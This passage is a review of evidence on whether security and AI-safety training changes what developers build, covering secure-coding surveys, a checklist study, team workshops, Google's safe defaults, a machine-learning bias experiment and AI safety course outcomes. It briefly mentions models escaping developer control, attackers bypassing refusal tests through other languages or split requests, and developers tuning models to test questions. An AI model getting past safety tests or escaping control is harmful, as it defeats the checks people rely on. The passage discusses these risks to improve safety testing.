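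The bonus also gives teams a reason to improve their scanner results rather than the program's security. In the example above, the team earned its 5 points while adding 30 issues, because its code grew faster than its issue count. A team could also leave easy mistakes in the first version and fix them later for credit, or rewrite a line so that the scanner no longer detects the problem. Rass and colleagues saw no obvious signs of gaming in the teams' records but acknowledge that subtle gaming would be hard to detect.

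The paper says that the improvement did not come from inflated code volume, because both groups' code grew similarly, but its figures don't fit this well. By the end, the phone apps in the security condition were on average about 79% longer than the other condition's and had 38% more issues, although they had fewer issues per line. Larger teams explain some of the extra code, since teams in the security condition averaged 6.5 students, compared with 5.3 in the other. The results for server code are more encouraging, because the security condition's code was about 50% longer but had 73% fewer issues.

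It is also unclear how much of this was security. One of the three scanners, Detekt, looks for general quality problems in code written in Kotlin, and the researchers counted its findings because bad code can become insecure. In their pilot study, Detekt produced most of the issues in the two Kotlin projects. It doesn't check Java, which 11 of the 14 teams used for their servers, so a team's choice of language could change its score. The scanners also count a trivial warning the same as a critical flaw. Nobody attacked the finished games to test whether those from teams with better scores were harder to break into.

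An AI company that paid its teams for better results on an automated safety test would face a similar problem. Developers might tune the model to the questions in the test instead of making it safer. The company could guard against this by also checking a sample of systems with tests that the teams haven't seen and that don't affect their pay.

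## Training and other measures in working software teams

Working developers usually have customers waiting for the next version of their software, unlike the students in Klagenfurt who could earn bonus points for cleaner code in their games. Many working developers have also never been offered security training.

### How much training developers get

Ryan, Roedig and Stol (2024), in *Training Developers to Code Securely*, analysed an online survey of 962 people in 59 countries who regularly write code. The survey asked whether they had ever been offered training in software security or privacy at work. Of the respondents, 39.6% said yes, 51.5% said no, and 8.9% said the question did not apply to them.

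Even the 39.6% overstates how many had learned to write secure code. Of the 381 people who said yes, 220 described training in secure coding, 40 described general security training, such as how to avoid phishing, and 27 described only privacy training. Most of the rest left the description blank, so some of them may also have had training in secure coding.

Most of the 220 developers described training that had at least some relevance to their work, but the quality varied widely. One person only had to read and sign a document about the company's commitment to security. Another missed the course "due to project pressures". Six people spoke well of Secure Code Warrior, a commercial training platform, while a seventh called it "mostly a waste of time" because it covered problems that the team didn't have. These are developers' opinions of their training and don't show whether it changed their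 code.

In a later summary of the same survey, *Software security is your highest priority. Do your developers know that?* (2026), Ryan, Roedig and Stol count only 36 people, or 3.7% of the sample, whose training was relevant and at least monthly. The true share is probably higher, because most people didn't say how often they had training. The sample also isn't random, because Ryan and colleagues found most respondents by asking well-known programmers to post a link. They closed the survey in January 2022. AI companies may well train their staff more, but the survey can't show whether they do.

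Developers more often know that a risk exists than what to do about it. Gasiba, Lechner and colleagues (2021), in *Is Secure Coding Education in the Industry Needed?*, surveyed 194 industrial software developers and asked each about three common weaknesses in their main programming language. On average, 71% knew of the weakness and 71% understood what an attacker could do with it, but only 49% said they could recognise it in code and 50% that they knew how to avoid writing it. The developers were rating themselves, so the real figures may be lower. Most of them would already know what an awareness campaign told them, but a course with exercises could teach about half of them a skill they lacked.

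However, when Gasiba and colleagues asked people why they didn't use secure-coding guidelines, only four answers mentioned limited knowledge. Twelve were that security wasn't a requirement, and nine were that the work focused on products instead. Few people answered this question, but the results of an earlier pilot also suggest that lack of skill wasn't the main reason. In *Awareness of Secure Coding Guidelines in the Industry* (Gasiba, Lechner and colleagues, 2021), 59 developers at three companies filled in a version of the questionnaire. About 86% agreed that following the guidelines was important, but only 37% agreed that their company checked whether they did, and 48% knew of a company policy that required it.

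The 86% may be too high, because these developers were attending a secure coding workshop at the time. Gasiba and colleagues also design training games for developers and say they ran the larger survey to motivate such training, so they had some interest in finding a need for it. That makes it more notable that so many answers concern requirements and checks, which a course for developers can't supply.

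### A checklist and a course at one company

Ryan and colleagues looked for earlier research on whether secure-coding training makes code more secure, and found no study with that as its main question. Several studies touched on it, with confusing results. In one, Oliveira and colleagues wrote that developers' scores on a security task were "highly correlated" with having taken security classes. The correlation in their table is −0.313, which would mean people who had taken classes did somewhat worse.

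Results from a contest called Build It, Break It, Fix It, in which teams wrote programs and then attacked each other's, have also caused confusion. The organisers reported a fairly large effect of an online security course, but it was not statistically significant (p = 0.086). Later papers on the same contest reported only that there was no significant effect, and a literature review then cited one of them as evidence that training doesn't matter much. A small study that narrowly misses significance can't support that conclusion, nor can it show that the course worked.

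*OWASP Secure Coding Practices Checklist and Training* (Šmarjov, 2020), a master's thesis from Tallinn University of Technology, comes closer to the question because it counts flaws in a real product. It studies a technology company with about 300 software engineers and a bug bounty, which paid outside hackers for reporting vulnerabilities. From 2017, the company offered engineers an exercise in which teams defended a small network of web services against attacks. From 2018, project teams were also supposed to complete a checklist of 202 security requirements, written by the non-profit OWASP, before handing over a new feature.

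Šmarjov traced the reported flaws back to 78 projects on the company's web application. The table splits the same 78 projects in two ways.

| Projects | Number | With at least one reported flaw | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team completed the checklist | 45 | 10 | 22% |
| Team did not complete it | 33 | 15 | 45% |
| Project lead had attended the exercise | 50 | 12 | 24% |
| Project lead had not | 28 | 13 | 46% |

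Šmarjov concludes that the checklist reduced the number of flaws, their severity and the money paid to hackers, while training significantly affected only the "distribution" of flaws, meaning whether a project had any reported flaw at all. This makes training sound much weaker than it looks in the table, where the two did about equally well on that measure. The odds of a reported flaw were 2.92 times higher without the checklist and 2.74 times higher without a trained lead. Because there were so few projects, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, running from about 1.1 to 7.8 for the checklist and from 1.0 to 7.4 for training.

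The two measures had different results among the 25 projects that had a flaw. Teams that had completed the checklist had less severe flaws and cost the company less in payouts, while a trained lead made no visible difference to either. But the training comparison covered only 13 projects against 12, so it could easily have missed a useful effect. The main results are also fragile. Šmarjov reports p-values of 0.030 for the checklist and 0.042 for training, but a standard correction for small samples raises them to about 0.054 and 0.075, above the usual 0.05 threshold.

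The company didn't assign the measures at random, so even a larger sample would not settle whether either one caused the difference. For example, Šmarjov counted only leads who had attended the exercise before their project, so a lead in 2019 had had more opportunity to attend than one in 2018. Teams may also have become more used to the checklist over time. If so, both measures were more common in later projects. Hackers also had less time to find flaws in later projects before the data ended in December 2019, so those projects would look safer even if neither measure had any effect.

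The company was changing in other ways too. In mid-2018 it reorganised its engineers and let them choose which projects to join. All 78 projects came after the reorganisation, so it can't explain the gap by itself, but early teams may have made more mistakes while getting used to the new system. Engineers also gained experience from fixing flaws that hackers had reported, and the company may have adopted better tools.

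Selection may have made the checklist in particular look more effective. A team that works through 202 requirements is probably careful, or at least has time to spare. When a checklist looked suspicious, for instance because every item was marked "done", Šmarjov asked the person responsible and discarded it if they admitted not checking the items. This was a reasonable way to clean the data, but it kept some careless teams out of the checklist group. He also had to judge which project had caused each flaw, and he had expected from the start that the checklist would work better than the training. He checked his judgements with 11 project leads, which should have limited any bias from this expectation.

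There is still good reason to think the checklist helped. Teams answer its security questions while they are finishing a project, whereas the exercise may have taken place a year earlier. The students in Bonn protected passwords far more often when asked to, and with a checklist every team is asked every time. An AI company could use a checklist before a test or a release, provided someone looks at the answers.

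### After the consultants leave

Some researchers have followed teams for months to see what they do after training. Poller, Kocksch and colleagues (2017), in *Can security become a routine?*, studied a software group that had hired security consultants. The consultants attacked the group's product, reported the vulnerabilities they found and held a training session. The group's members came to understand security better, and they fixed the flaws in a separate phase for stabilising the product. But they went on developing new features as before.

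*Interventions for Long Term Software Security*, by Weir, Becker and colleagues, gives two reasons for the outcome in this group of about 15 members. Pressure to add features left little attention for security, and the group's way of organising its work had no place for a goal as vague as "improving security". Unlike a new feature, security in general has no description, no deadline and nobody who wants it. The consultants' job was to challenge the developers and teach them about flaws in the product, not to advise them on changing their routines. The members agreed that something needed to change but defended the structure that prevented it.

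Poller and colleagues studied a single group and observed its routines rather than counting flaws in later versions of the product, so the study can't show how often training fails in this way. It does show in detail how developers can learn the lesson, agree with it and repair the current product without changing how they build the next one. In the behaviour model from Michie and colleagues, these developers had gained capability and some motivation but not opportunity.

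A real breach doesn't always change how a team works. In an international survey, Ryan and colleagues asked people whose code had been breached what happened afterwards. More than half reported lasting improvements, about a quarter reported no improvements, and the rest said their teams had dropped the improvements within a few months. Since even a real breach can fail to change a team's habits, a course about hypothetical ones will probably need managers' support to do so.

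In *An Analysis of the Role of Situated Learning*, Tuladhar, Lende and colleagues (2021) studied a company where managers did help. One of the researchers worked there as a software engineer for eight months. According to Ryan and colleagues' summary, senior management had started a drive for better security, but developers at first struggled to apply their formal training to their daily work. Their security practices improved once they discussed security every day and learned from problems in their own code. The company differed from Poller's group in many ways, so the contrast doesn't prove that management made the difference.

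Without using a security expert, Weir and colleagues tried to change how three software teams work. They gave each team about six hours of workshops over three months. In the first workshop, developers played a game about defending a product against attacks. In the second, they listed what an attacker might want from their own product and how to prevent it. Short monthly meetings followed, mainly as reminders. This took between 24 and 58 hours of staff time per team, plus about 15 hours for the facilitator.

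Team A, at a British company of about 50 people, makes software for sensitive management data. Team B is a tiny non-profit that gives young people work experience in computing. Team C belongs to a large multinational. The researchers interviewed members before and after the workshops, and spoke to the leaders of Teams A and B again a year later.

| Team | Change after the workshops | One year later |
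|---|---|---|
| A | Automatic check for software components with known flaws | Still part of the process |
| A | Regular review of one common type of flaw | Stopped for lack of time |
| A | A secret "saboteur" who planted flaws for reviewers to find | Stopped after colleagues took an honest mistake for sabotage |
| B | Listing possible threats to a project | Part of the induction for new students |
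| B | Attention to security in code reviews | An item on the review form |
| C | No identifiable change to the product or process | No reply |

The changes that lasted had mostly become part of a tool, a form or an induction. The two that lapsed needed people to keep finding time for them, or to put up with some embarrassment. This pattern comes from only two teams, but it fits the evidence on decay, because people filling in a form still have to answer its questions after they have forgotten the workshop.

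Team C gained little, partly because it already used most of the practices the workshops recommended. Several members said communication about security had improved. They also said their products needed approval from a separate security team, which gave them no guidance and kept past incidents confidential, making it hard to learn from those incidents. One participant suggested including security in employees' performance targets.

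The evidence is too weak to support Weir and colleagues' claim that their results prove such workshops can produce long-term improvements in security. All the results come from interviews with participants, and nobody inspected the code. The lead researcher had invented the game and facilitated the workshops, so participants may have wanted to give him good news. There was no comparison team, and Team A had already been thinking about its regular reviews before the workshops. The researchers acknowledge that they can't be certain that the teams carried out the changes or that the changes made the code safer.

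Pressure from customers may also partly explain the changes that lasted. After a year, Team A's leader said that every sale brought "stringent questions around security", and that the company couldn't sell its software without good answers. This gives the team a reason to keep checking its components even without the workshops' influence.

### Making the safe way the default

If forms and automatic checks last longer than good intentions, a company might do better to build safety into its tools from the start. Ryan and colleagues quote Wurster and van Oorschot, who argued in 2008 that the best approach is to "develop and enforce technical solutions" instead of assuming that education will make developers do the right thing. Google has since done this on a large scale. Christoph Kern, a security engineer there, explains the reasoning in *Developer Ecosystems for Software Safety* (2024).

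SQL injection is an old and common kind of attack on databases. Suppose a website lets users search for a name. The program inserts what the user types into a command and sends the command to the database. If the user types a piece of a command instead of a name, the database may run it and return everyone's records.

A course teaches developers to keep the user's text separate from the database command, but they have to remember to do this every time. If a company's software contains 2,000 database commands, even an excellent course that gets developers to write 99% of them correctly would leave 20 vulnerable.

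The alternative is to change the library, the shared code through which every program reaches the database. The new version accepts a command only if a programmer wrote all of its text in advance. User input has to be passed separately, and the database treats it purely as data. If a developer mixes the two, the program won't build, and she gets an error message within seconds. She doesn't need to have taken the course or even know that SQL injection exists.

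A few programs have a legitimate reason to break the rule, so the library offers a clearly labelled exception, and a security specialist has to approve each use. The specialists can then examine a handful of exceptions instead of 2,000 commands. Kern reports that such measures have nearly eliminated some common types of vulnerability from many of Google's web applications.

Several years of figures from Android, Google's phone operating system, cover another type of flaw, the memory-safety flaw. Such a flaw lets a program read or change computer memory it shouldn't, for example by continuing past the end of a list. In C and C++, programmers are largely responsible for preventing these flaws. In Rust, a newer language, the compiler (the program that turns source code into a working application) rejects most code that could cause them. Around 2019, Android's developers began writing more of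 their new code in Rust and other memory-safe languages.

Memory-safety flaws fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024, according to Google's *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024). Google reported in *Rust in Android* (2025) that the share had fallen below 20%. The number of these flaws also fell, from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022, so the share did not shrink over those years simply because other flaws became more common.

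Google achieved this without rewriting most of the old code. It explains that vulnerabilities are concentrated in new or recently changed code, because people gradually find and fix the flaws in code that stays the same. Once new code is safe, few new flaws replace the ones people fix. By the same reasoning, an AI company might gain a lot from a safe template for new test environments, even if it left the older ones alone for a while.

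Google also estimates that its Rust code has about a thousand times fewer memory-safety flaws per line than its C and C++ code. This estimate is rough because it relies on a single flaw in about five million lines of Rust, which the company caught before release. Some flaws in the newer code may not have been found yet. Google reports that it had to undo larger changes about a quarter as often when they were in Rust, so the safer language doesn't seem to have made the work less reliable in other ways.

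This evidence is the company's own account of its success, and there was no control group. Android added other protections in the same years, and the engineers who chose Rust first may have been unusually capable. Still, the fall is large and has continued for years, and the mechanism is clear, since the compiler rejects the faulty code whoever wrote it. No study of secure-coding training has shown anything comparable in a real product. But nobody has randomly assigned teams to training or safer tools, so the size of the safer tools' advantage over training is unknown.

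### What defaults still require

Defaults work best against flaws that somebody can define exactly. A compiler can detect that a program may run past the end of a list, but it can't determine which employees should be able to read a salary file. An AI company can block internet access in the template for its test environments, so that an engineer has to ask for an exception, but it can't build a tool to determine whether a model is safe enough to release, because experts disagree about what that means.

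The person who designs the default needs to understand the risk very well, because a network template that overlooks one route to the internet would repeat that mistake in every test. This is a reason to teach a few people thoroughly, particularly those who maintain shared tools and those who approve exceptions. A default that gets in the way of legitimate work will produce many requests for exceptions, and a reviewer who doesn't understand the danger may approve them all.

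Teams must then adopt the tool. In the international survey, only 32% of developers on teams in small organisations and 45% of those in medium-sized ones said security tools were available to them. Ryan and colleagues warn that safer tools may be of little use if nobody encourages developers to use them, as happened with the Bonn students who left their framework's password protection switched off. Even after a team adopts a tool, the problems it finds can go unfixed. Team A's automatic check found outdated components, but after a year the team had never cleared the whole list, because repairs competed with new features for the team's time.

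Adopting a safer tool can require a lot of teaching. Google's Android team wrote a course, *Comprehensive Rust*, for engineers who had spent years writing C++ and had to learn Rust. The course changed what developers built by getting them to use a tool that would catch their mistakes later, so it didn't have to make them remember every danger.

Ryan and colleagues agree that technical solutions matter but reply that "programmers cannot be left in ignorance of what is needed". Developers use many languages and libraries, each with its own weaknesses, and most don't work at a company that can afford to rebuild its tools as Google did. For a small AI company, a guide and a checklist may be all that is practical at first. A large company with hundreds of engineers running similar tests has much less reason to depend on each engineer remembering the rules.

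## Experiments with people who build AI systems

In *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) tested a reminder and a written guide on about 400 machine-learning engineers. They measured the models the engineers built, which quizzes and questionnaires don't do.

### An experiment with skewed data

Each engineer wrote a program to predict people's scores on a maths test from details that might appear on a job application. The programs then predicted the scores of 20,000 people in an international survey of adult skills, so the researchers could compare every prediction with a real result. Employers use similar programs to screen applicants, and one that underestimates women's ability could keep women from being hired.

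About 80% of the engineers were taking a machine-learning bootcamp at a large research university, where the task was graded homework. They had 1.2 years of work experience on average, and 31% had worked as software engineers at a household-name company. The researchers also hired 60 freelancers, who averaged nearly four years of experience.

A model of this kind is trained on data from people whose scores the engineer already has. If those people are unusual, its predictions about others will be skewed. For example, if a company has test results only for its own staff, and has hired few women who are good at maths, a model trained on those results will underestimate women's maths ability in general. Google's *Fairness*, a lesson for engineers, calls this selection bias. The same bias makes volunteers for a safety course a poor guide to everybody else.

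The researchers randomly assigned the engineers to four groups.

| Training data | Help for the engineer |
|---|---|
| Skewed against women | None (the control group) |
| Representative | None |
| Skewed against women | A non-technical reminder that the data might be biased |
| Skewed against women | The reminder and a short, jargon-free guide to correcting skewed data |

One method the guide drew on gives more weight to the kinds of people who are missing from the data:

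weight = share of the people the model will judge / share of the training data

If women with technical degrees are 6% of applicants but only 2% of the training data, each of their records gets a weight of 3, so it counts three times in training. Another method creates artificial examples of people from groups underrepresented in the data.

The researchers rewarded all the engineers for accurate predictions about a representative set of people. Under the experiment's registered plan (Cowgill and Dell'Acqua, 2019), students had to reach a certain accuracy to pass and could earn extra credit beyond that. Within each group, the researchers randomly set the pass mark and the extra credit at one of two levels each, to test whether stronger incentives would reduce bias. Freelancers competed for prizes and bonuses.

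The researchers also audited the programs with pairs of candidates who were identical except for gender. If a program predicts 270 for the man and 262 for the woman, gender alone accounts for the eight-point gap. A program that doesn't use gender will always pass this test, but it can still underestimate women if, for example, it predicts scores that are too low for part-time workers and most part-time workers are women. Comparing predictions with real scores can reveal that kind of bias too.

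### What changed the models

Skewed data caused most of the bias, and engineers who received representative data built less biased models. About a third of this benefit came from engineers spending more hours on their models and responding more strongly to the incentives when they had better data. Cowgill and colleagues suggest that an extra hour of work achieves more when the data is good, so engineers are more willing to put it in. The one-third estimate is less certain than the overall benefit, because the researchers assigned the data at random but the engineers chose their own hours.

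Like a safe default, representative data also helps engineers who don't know about the problem. But collecting it may cost far more than sending a reminder.

The reminder also made the models more accurate, though mainly by reducing variance, not bias. Bias here means how far the predictions are from the truth on average, and variance measures how widely they scatter around their own average. The two add up to the total error:

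average squared error = bias² + variance

Suppose a woman's real score is 280 and four engineers' models each predict it. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Case | Four predictions | Average | Bias | Variance | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 230, 250, 270, 290 | 260 | −20 | 500 | 900 |
| Less scatter | 250, 250, 270, 270 | 260 | −20 | 100 | 500 |
| No bias | 250, 270, 290, 310 | 280 | 0 | 500 | 500 |

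Accuracy improves equally in the second and third cases, but in the second the models still underestimate her by 20 points on average. The reminder mostly had the second effect, improving accuracy without correcting the average underestimate. It may have made engineers check their work more carefully, which would catch erratic models but would not reveal which people were missing from the data. A company that tracked only overall accuracy would have concluded that its bias-awareness campaign had worked.

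Engineers who understood the guide reduced the bias in their models. Most did not follow its advice, however, and the group given the guide built worse models than the group given only the reminder.

The engineers who understood the guide may have built less biased models partly because they were more skilled, and might have done so without it. Comparing the two randomly assigned groups avoids this problem.

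Cowgill and Dell'Acqua anticipated in their plan that programmers might misunderstand the techniques, ignore them or apply them incorrectly. That could explain why the guide didn't help, but not why it did harm. Engineers may have spent time on the guide that they would otherwise have spent improving their models. Some may also have tried the correction and got it wrong. Even a correct weighting can make predictions more erratic, because the model then depends heavily on a few people's data.

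Correcting for a skewed sample is also hard by intuition. In the laboratory experiment in *Endogenous sample selection* (2018), participants could see all the data they needed to make the correction, but almost none corrected fully. Most relied on simple rules that removed part of the error. Engineers may therefore need to practise the technique and get feedback, which a document can't provide.

The researchers found no evidence that female engineers, minority engineers, or those who scored low on a test of implicit gender bias wrote less biased programs. Klein (2020), in *Seeking More Objective AI Algorithms*, summarises a talk by Cowgill as showing that both biased data and biased programmers affected the results. But the researchers' evidence about programmers mostly concerns effort and incentives, not prejudice. A course to make engineers less prejudiced would therefore probably have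 done little to reduce bias in these models.

The mix of men and women on a team could still matter. Programs written by different men tended to make similar errors, so averaging the predictions of two men's programs left many of those errors in place. Averaging predictions from a man's program and a woman's program worked better because their errors were less alike.

This is strong evidence by the standards of the field, because the researchers assigned the help at random and measured the finished product. However, their four-page workshop paper gives the direction of most effects but not their size, so readers can't tell whether the guide did serious harm or made a trivial difference. The researchers describe the trial as preregistered, but the registry lists a start date of 3 May 2019 and a registration date of 20 May. The first group of students may therefore have begun before the plan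 was on record, though the autumn group came later. The researchers also planned for 464 programmers, including 200 freelancers, but the final sample was smaller and mostly students. Students working for a grade may read a guide differently from employees who will have to maintain the model for years.

### Noticing a problem and intending to fix it

Good documentation might show an engineer what is wrong with the dataset she is using, which a general reminder that data may be biased doesn't do. Boyd (2020) tested datasheets in a doctoral dissertation, *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*. A datasheet accompanies a dataset and explains its purpose and contents, how it was collected and cleaned, and what it is suitable for.

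Boyd asked machine-learning engineers to think aloud while they worked with unfamiliar data for facial recognition. Those with a datasheet noticed ethical problems earlier and more often than those without one, and relied on it heavily to understand the problems. Boyd describes recognising a problem and understanding its particulars as steps that come before deciding what to do about it.

The study doesn't show that the engineers went on to build fairer systems. Thinking aloud for a researcher also gives people an unusual reason to read carefully. An engineer working alone may skim the datasheet, as the hospital staff in San Diego did with their training pages. Still, a datasheet has an advantage over a general course because it comes with the data and describes that data's specific faults. If the engineers in Cowgill's experiment had read that their sample included few women with technical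 degrees, they would have known what to correct.

Teaching can also make people better at recognising bias in examples. In *I'm Not Confident in Debiasing AI Systems Since I Know Too Little*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2023) tested two online tutorials on 18 people: eight AI researchers, three developers, two product managers and five students. In the first tutorial, participants ran a hiring model on two datasets, one of which showed companies rejecting women who had performed well. They compared the model's decisions, edited the biased data and ran the model again, then tried removing gender from the data. The second tutorial applied similar ideas to a program that completes search queries. The session took about an hour.

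Participants answered the same six knowledge questions before the tutorials and after each one. The table shows how many of the 18 answered two of them correctly.

| Question | Before | After the first tutorial | After the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which situations contain gender bias? | 5 | 8 | 9 |
| Which methods reduce it? | 4 | 9 | 10 |

Zhou and colleagues consider the tutorials effective, but this evidence can't establish that because there was no untrained group, and people may do better on questions they have already seen. The sample is also tiny. Even if four people improved on the first question and none got worse, the p-value would be 0.125, which is not significant. On the second question, six people improving and none getting worse would give 0.03. Half the participants still couldn't identify the biased situations at the end.

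One of the lessons, removing gender from the data, is also less useful than it seems, because a model can still use other details that go with gender. Boyd gives a similar example in which an algorithm that predicts parole decisions could use a person's postcode in place of race. An engineer could apply the lesson correctly and still produce a model that underestimates women, even though it passes the gender-swap audit.

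In interviews after the tutorials, several participants said they would pay more attention to bias in their work. One man, who had cared little about the subject because it did not harm him, said he now realised that stereotypes in AI "caused real harm to women". These intentions may be sincere, but participants expressed them to the team that had designed the tutorials, and nobody checked what they built afterwards.

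Some participants also explained why they might not be able to act on what they had learned. A product manager had once proposed a less stereotypical character for a chatbot that taught children English, but her manager rejected it because the start-up wanted to ship quickly. Another participant, who managed a video platform's recommendation algorithm, said that reducing bias could worsen the company's main performance measures, since most of its users were men. In Cowgill's experiment, by contrast, an engineer who removed bias could expect a better grade. Education may have even less effect at a company where making a model fairer means missing a target.

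Reading a set of principles seems to have less effect than working through examples on what developers say they would do. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) gave 11 written dilemmas to 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. They told some participants to consider the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body, and observed no effect on their answers compared with those of a control group.

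The participants were software developers in general, not specifically people who build AI. With 168 people, the experiment could also have missed a modest effect. If half had read the code and everyone had answered yes or no to a single dilemma, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the groups could extend about 15 percentage points either way. Combining 11 dilemmas narrows the interval, but by less than 11 separate experiments would, because each person's answers are probably related.

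A code of ethics is also less specific than an employer's instructions. In the password-storage experiments, telling programmers to store passwords securely changed their code, perhaps because they knew exactly what was expected. A developer who reads that she should avoid harm still has to work out what that means for the feature she is writing.

News stories may be more persuasive. It Will Never Work in Theory (2022), a site that reviews software research, highlights another result from the same study: participants who knew of a real case of unethical practice were less likely to say that they would do the same thing. But this comparison included very few people, and the researchers didn't choose at random who had heard the news. People who follow stories about misconduct in the technology industry may already be more cautious. NC State's (2018) announcement of the study makes clear that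 participants only stated how they would respond, so neither result shows what they would do with a deadline approaching.

### When the lesson reaches managers

Many of the obstacles that Zhou's participants described were decisions by managers. In *The Managerial Effects of Algorithmic Fairness Activism*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and Matz (2020) tested whether arguments about fairness change such decisions. They randomly assigned business decision-makers to read different arguments about AI and bias. Managers who read that algorithmic bias is inescapable were more likely to abandon AI and have people do the work instead. These managers also expected more lawsuits and bad publicity.

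So a short text can influence whether a company uses a system at all, which is a bigger decision than how an engineer weights her data. But the managers rejected AI even when it reduced gender and racial disparities, and even when engineers could have made it fairer. Arguments that compared AI with the company's existing practice made managers more willing to use it.

An AI company could make a similar mistake with a course on severe risks. If managers learn only that a new model is dangerous, they may hold it back without asking whether the older model that customers keep using is safer. If they learn only that the new model is better than the old one, they may release it before fixing a fixable problem. The course therefore needs to cover the alternatives as well as the danger.

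### From unfair predictions to severe risks

Underestimating a woman's maths score is very different from the severe risks of advanced AI, such as a model that helps someone make a weapon, breaks into outside computers or escapes its developers' control. The engineers in Cowgill's experiment each built a small program that only predicted maths scores, and the researchers could check 20,000 of those predictions against real test scores. Nobody has comparable data for catastrophes that have not happened, and a model that acts on its own can cause harm in ways its developers never thought to test.

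The guide also taught established methods for correcting a known fault, but no such methods exist for many severe risks. In addition, each engineer controlled a whole program. The experiment therefore provides almost no evidence about whether education would lead a company to delay a dangerous model.

It is more relevant to safety testing, where companies can have the same statistical problem. Suppose a team writes 1,000 test requests in English to measure how often a model will help with dangerous requests. The model might refuse 99% of them, but if attackers write in other languages or split a request into harmless-looking parts, the test is as unrepresentative as the skewed maths data, and the true refusal rate could be much lower. A reminder that "tests may miss things" might lead the team to repeat the same test more carefully, which would make the result more consistent but still wrong.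 Using a more representative set of requests would correct the error.

The result for the guide may apply less well today, because engineers in 2019 had to apply its methods themselves. An engineer can now ask an AI model to reweight a dataset, which should reduce mistakes in the correction, but she still has to know which people are missing from the data. A datasheet might help her more than a technical guide, although none of these experiments compared the two.

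An AI company could make that comparison fairly easily. It could randomly assign teams to receive either a guide or documentation of a test set's known gaps, then check how closely each team's estimate matched the model's behaviour on a hidden, more representative set.

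## What is known about the results of AI safety courses

Far more people have taken AI safety courses from independent organisations than have taken part in experiments on AI developers. BlueDot Impact, which runs free online courses, reports more than 10,000 alumni. Most of these organisations want to bring people into AI safety work, so they track their graduates' careers rather than the systems they build.

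### What the courses teach, and to whom

BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* is a 30-hour course that runs over six days or six weeks. Participants read and do written exercises, then discuss the material with about eight others and an expert. They learn how companies train models to behave as intended, how researchers examine a model's inner workings and test it for dangerous abilities, and how to limit the harm a misbehaving model could do. The course is for researchers, engineers and people early in their careers, and BlueDot presents it to engineers as a way to move into safety jobs.

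Other programmes are more intensive. ML4Good runs eight-day residential bootcamps, with one track for technical people and another for those interested in policy and strategy. MATS, a 12-week research fellowship, pairs each fellow with a mentor from an AI company or research group and pays a $15,000 stipend. About three quarters of its fellows stay for another 6 to 12 months.

Such a programme could make AI systems safer by changing what current developers do, such as by helping an engineer who already tests models to test them better. It could also change who enters the field, for example by persuading a physicist to join a safety team instead of a bank. The programmes mostly aim for this second effect, which changes AI systems only if the physicist does work that nobody else would have done and the company acts on it. Concern about AI can also lead people to found AI companies, so a career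 change doesn't necessarily make systems safer.

In BlueDot's *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective*, Jones (2024) judged that participants picked up knowledge very well, but that the course was doing an "okay, but not excellent" job on motivation and skills. This is one organiser's impression, but it resembles the gap between knowledge and behaviour in security training.

The course ended with a project, and 50% of participants submitted one, compared with 36% in the previous round. BlueDot had since added templates, weekly goals and more help, which may explain the rise. The share of projects rated "high-quality" also rose, from 42% to 56%, but BlueDot had started hiring judges more formally in that round, so the standard may have changed too.

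### BlueDot's 2022 course

The best-documented count of people working on AI safety after a course comes from BlueDot Impact, which ran one in 2022. It accepted 342 of 450 applicants. BlueDot estimated from the participants' application forms and CVs that 18 were already working on AI safety. Two years later, it searched for the participants online and surveyed them, and counted 123 working on AI safety roughly full-time. That is an increase of 105, from 5% of the class to 36%.

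BlueDot doesn't credit the course with recruiting all 105. According to their applications, 85 already wanted to work in AI safety and had tentative plans for doing so. BlueDot says the course helped these people find good roles sooner and do better in them. The other 20 had planned a different career or had no plan, and BlueDot believes that most of them would not have entered the field without the course. (Its conclusion drops the "most" and counts all 20.)

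The course cost about £440 per student, or £150,000 in total. That is about £1,430 for each additional person working on AI safety if all 105 are counted, or £7,520 if only the 20 are. Either would be low compared with a researcher's annual salary.

Neither figure measures the course's effect, because BlueDot didn't find out how many similar people entered the field without taking the course. That number could be large, since interest in AI safety grew quickly after ChatGPT came out in late 2022. The cost per person depends heavily on it. Suppose 20% of the 324 people who were not yet working on AI safety would have started within two years anyway. That is about 65 people, which leaves 40 who started because of the course, at about £3,800 each. If 30% would have started anyway, only eight people started because of the course, at nearly £19,000 each.

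The figure of 20 relies on what people wrote in an application form, though it seems a more cautious estimate than 105. It could be too high, because someone with no career plan in 2022 might have read about ChatGPT a year later and changed direction without any course. It could also be too low, because some of the other 85 might have given up on their plans if they had not met people with the same interest. Jamie Bernardi, who helped run the course, has acknowledged that this kind of selection effect prevents organisers from knowing which later steps a course caused.

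BlueDot also didn't reliably record attendance in 2022, so some of the 342 may have done little of the course. It judged people's earlier work from their applications but their later work from online profiles and a survey, which may have turned up work that they would not mention in an application.

BlueDot could have looked up the 108 rejected applicants in the same way, which would have given a useful comparison. If 10% of them had entered the field, a good part of the increase among accepted applicants would seem to be due to the course, though BlueDot presumably rejected the weaker candidates, who may have been less likely to enter anyway. If 30% had entered, the course would probably have made little difference to how many people did.

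BlueDot now says on its website that 25% of its graduates get "impactful roles" within six months of a course, but it doesn't define such a role or explain how it counted. A quarter of 10,000 alumni would be 2,500 people, while BlueDot says on its technical course page that "100s" of the people it has trained now work on making AI go well. Both statements could be true if most alumni don't count as graduates, or if some impactful roles have nothing to do with AI, but readers can't tell whether either is the case.

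### A stricter count at AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp puts people interested in the field into small research teams for a few weeks. Its organisers commissioned an assessment of the camp from Arb Research. Arb's Holton and Yagudin tried to count only the people who would not otherwise have become AI safety researchers. They looked up 101 participants from three camps and surveyed participants from all camps.

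| How they counted | Result | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Published on AI or AI safety after the camp but not before | 21 of 101 | 20.8% |
| The same, without people who had earlier research experience in AI or a related field | 8 of 101 | 7.9% |
| Survey respondents who called the camp pivotal | 4 of 24 | 16.7% |
| The same, if nobody who ignored the survey was converted | 4 of 249 | 1.6% |

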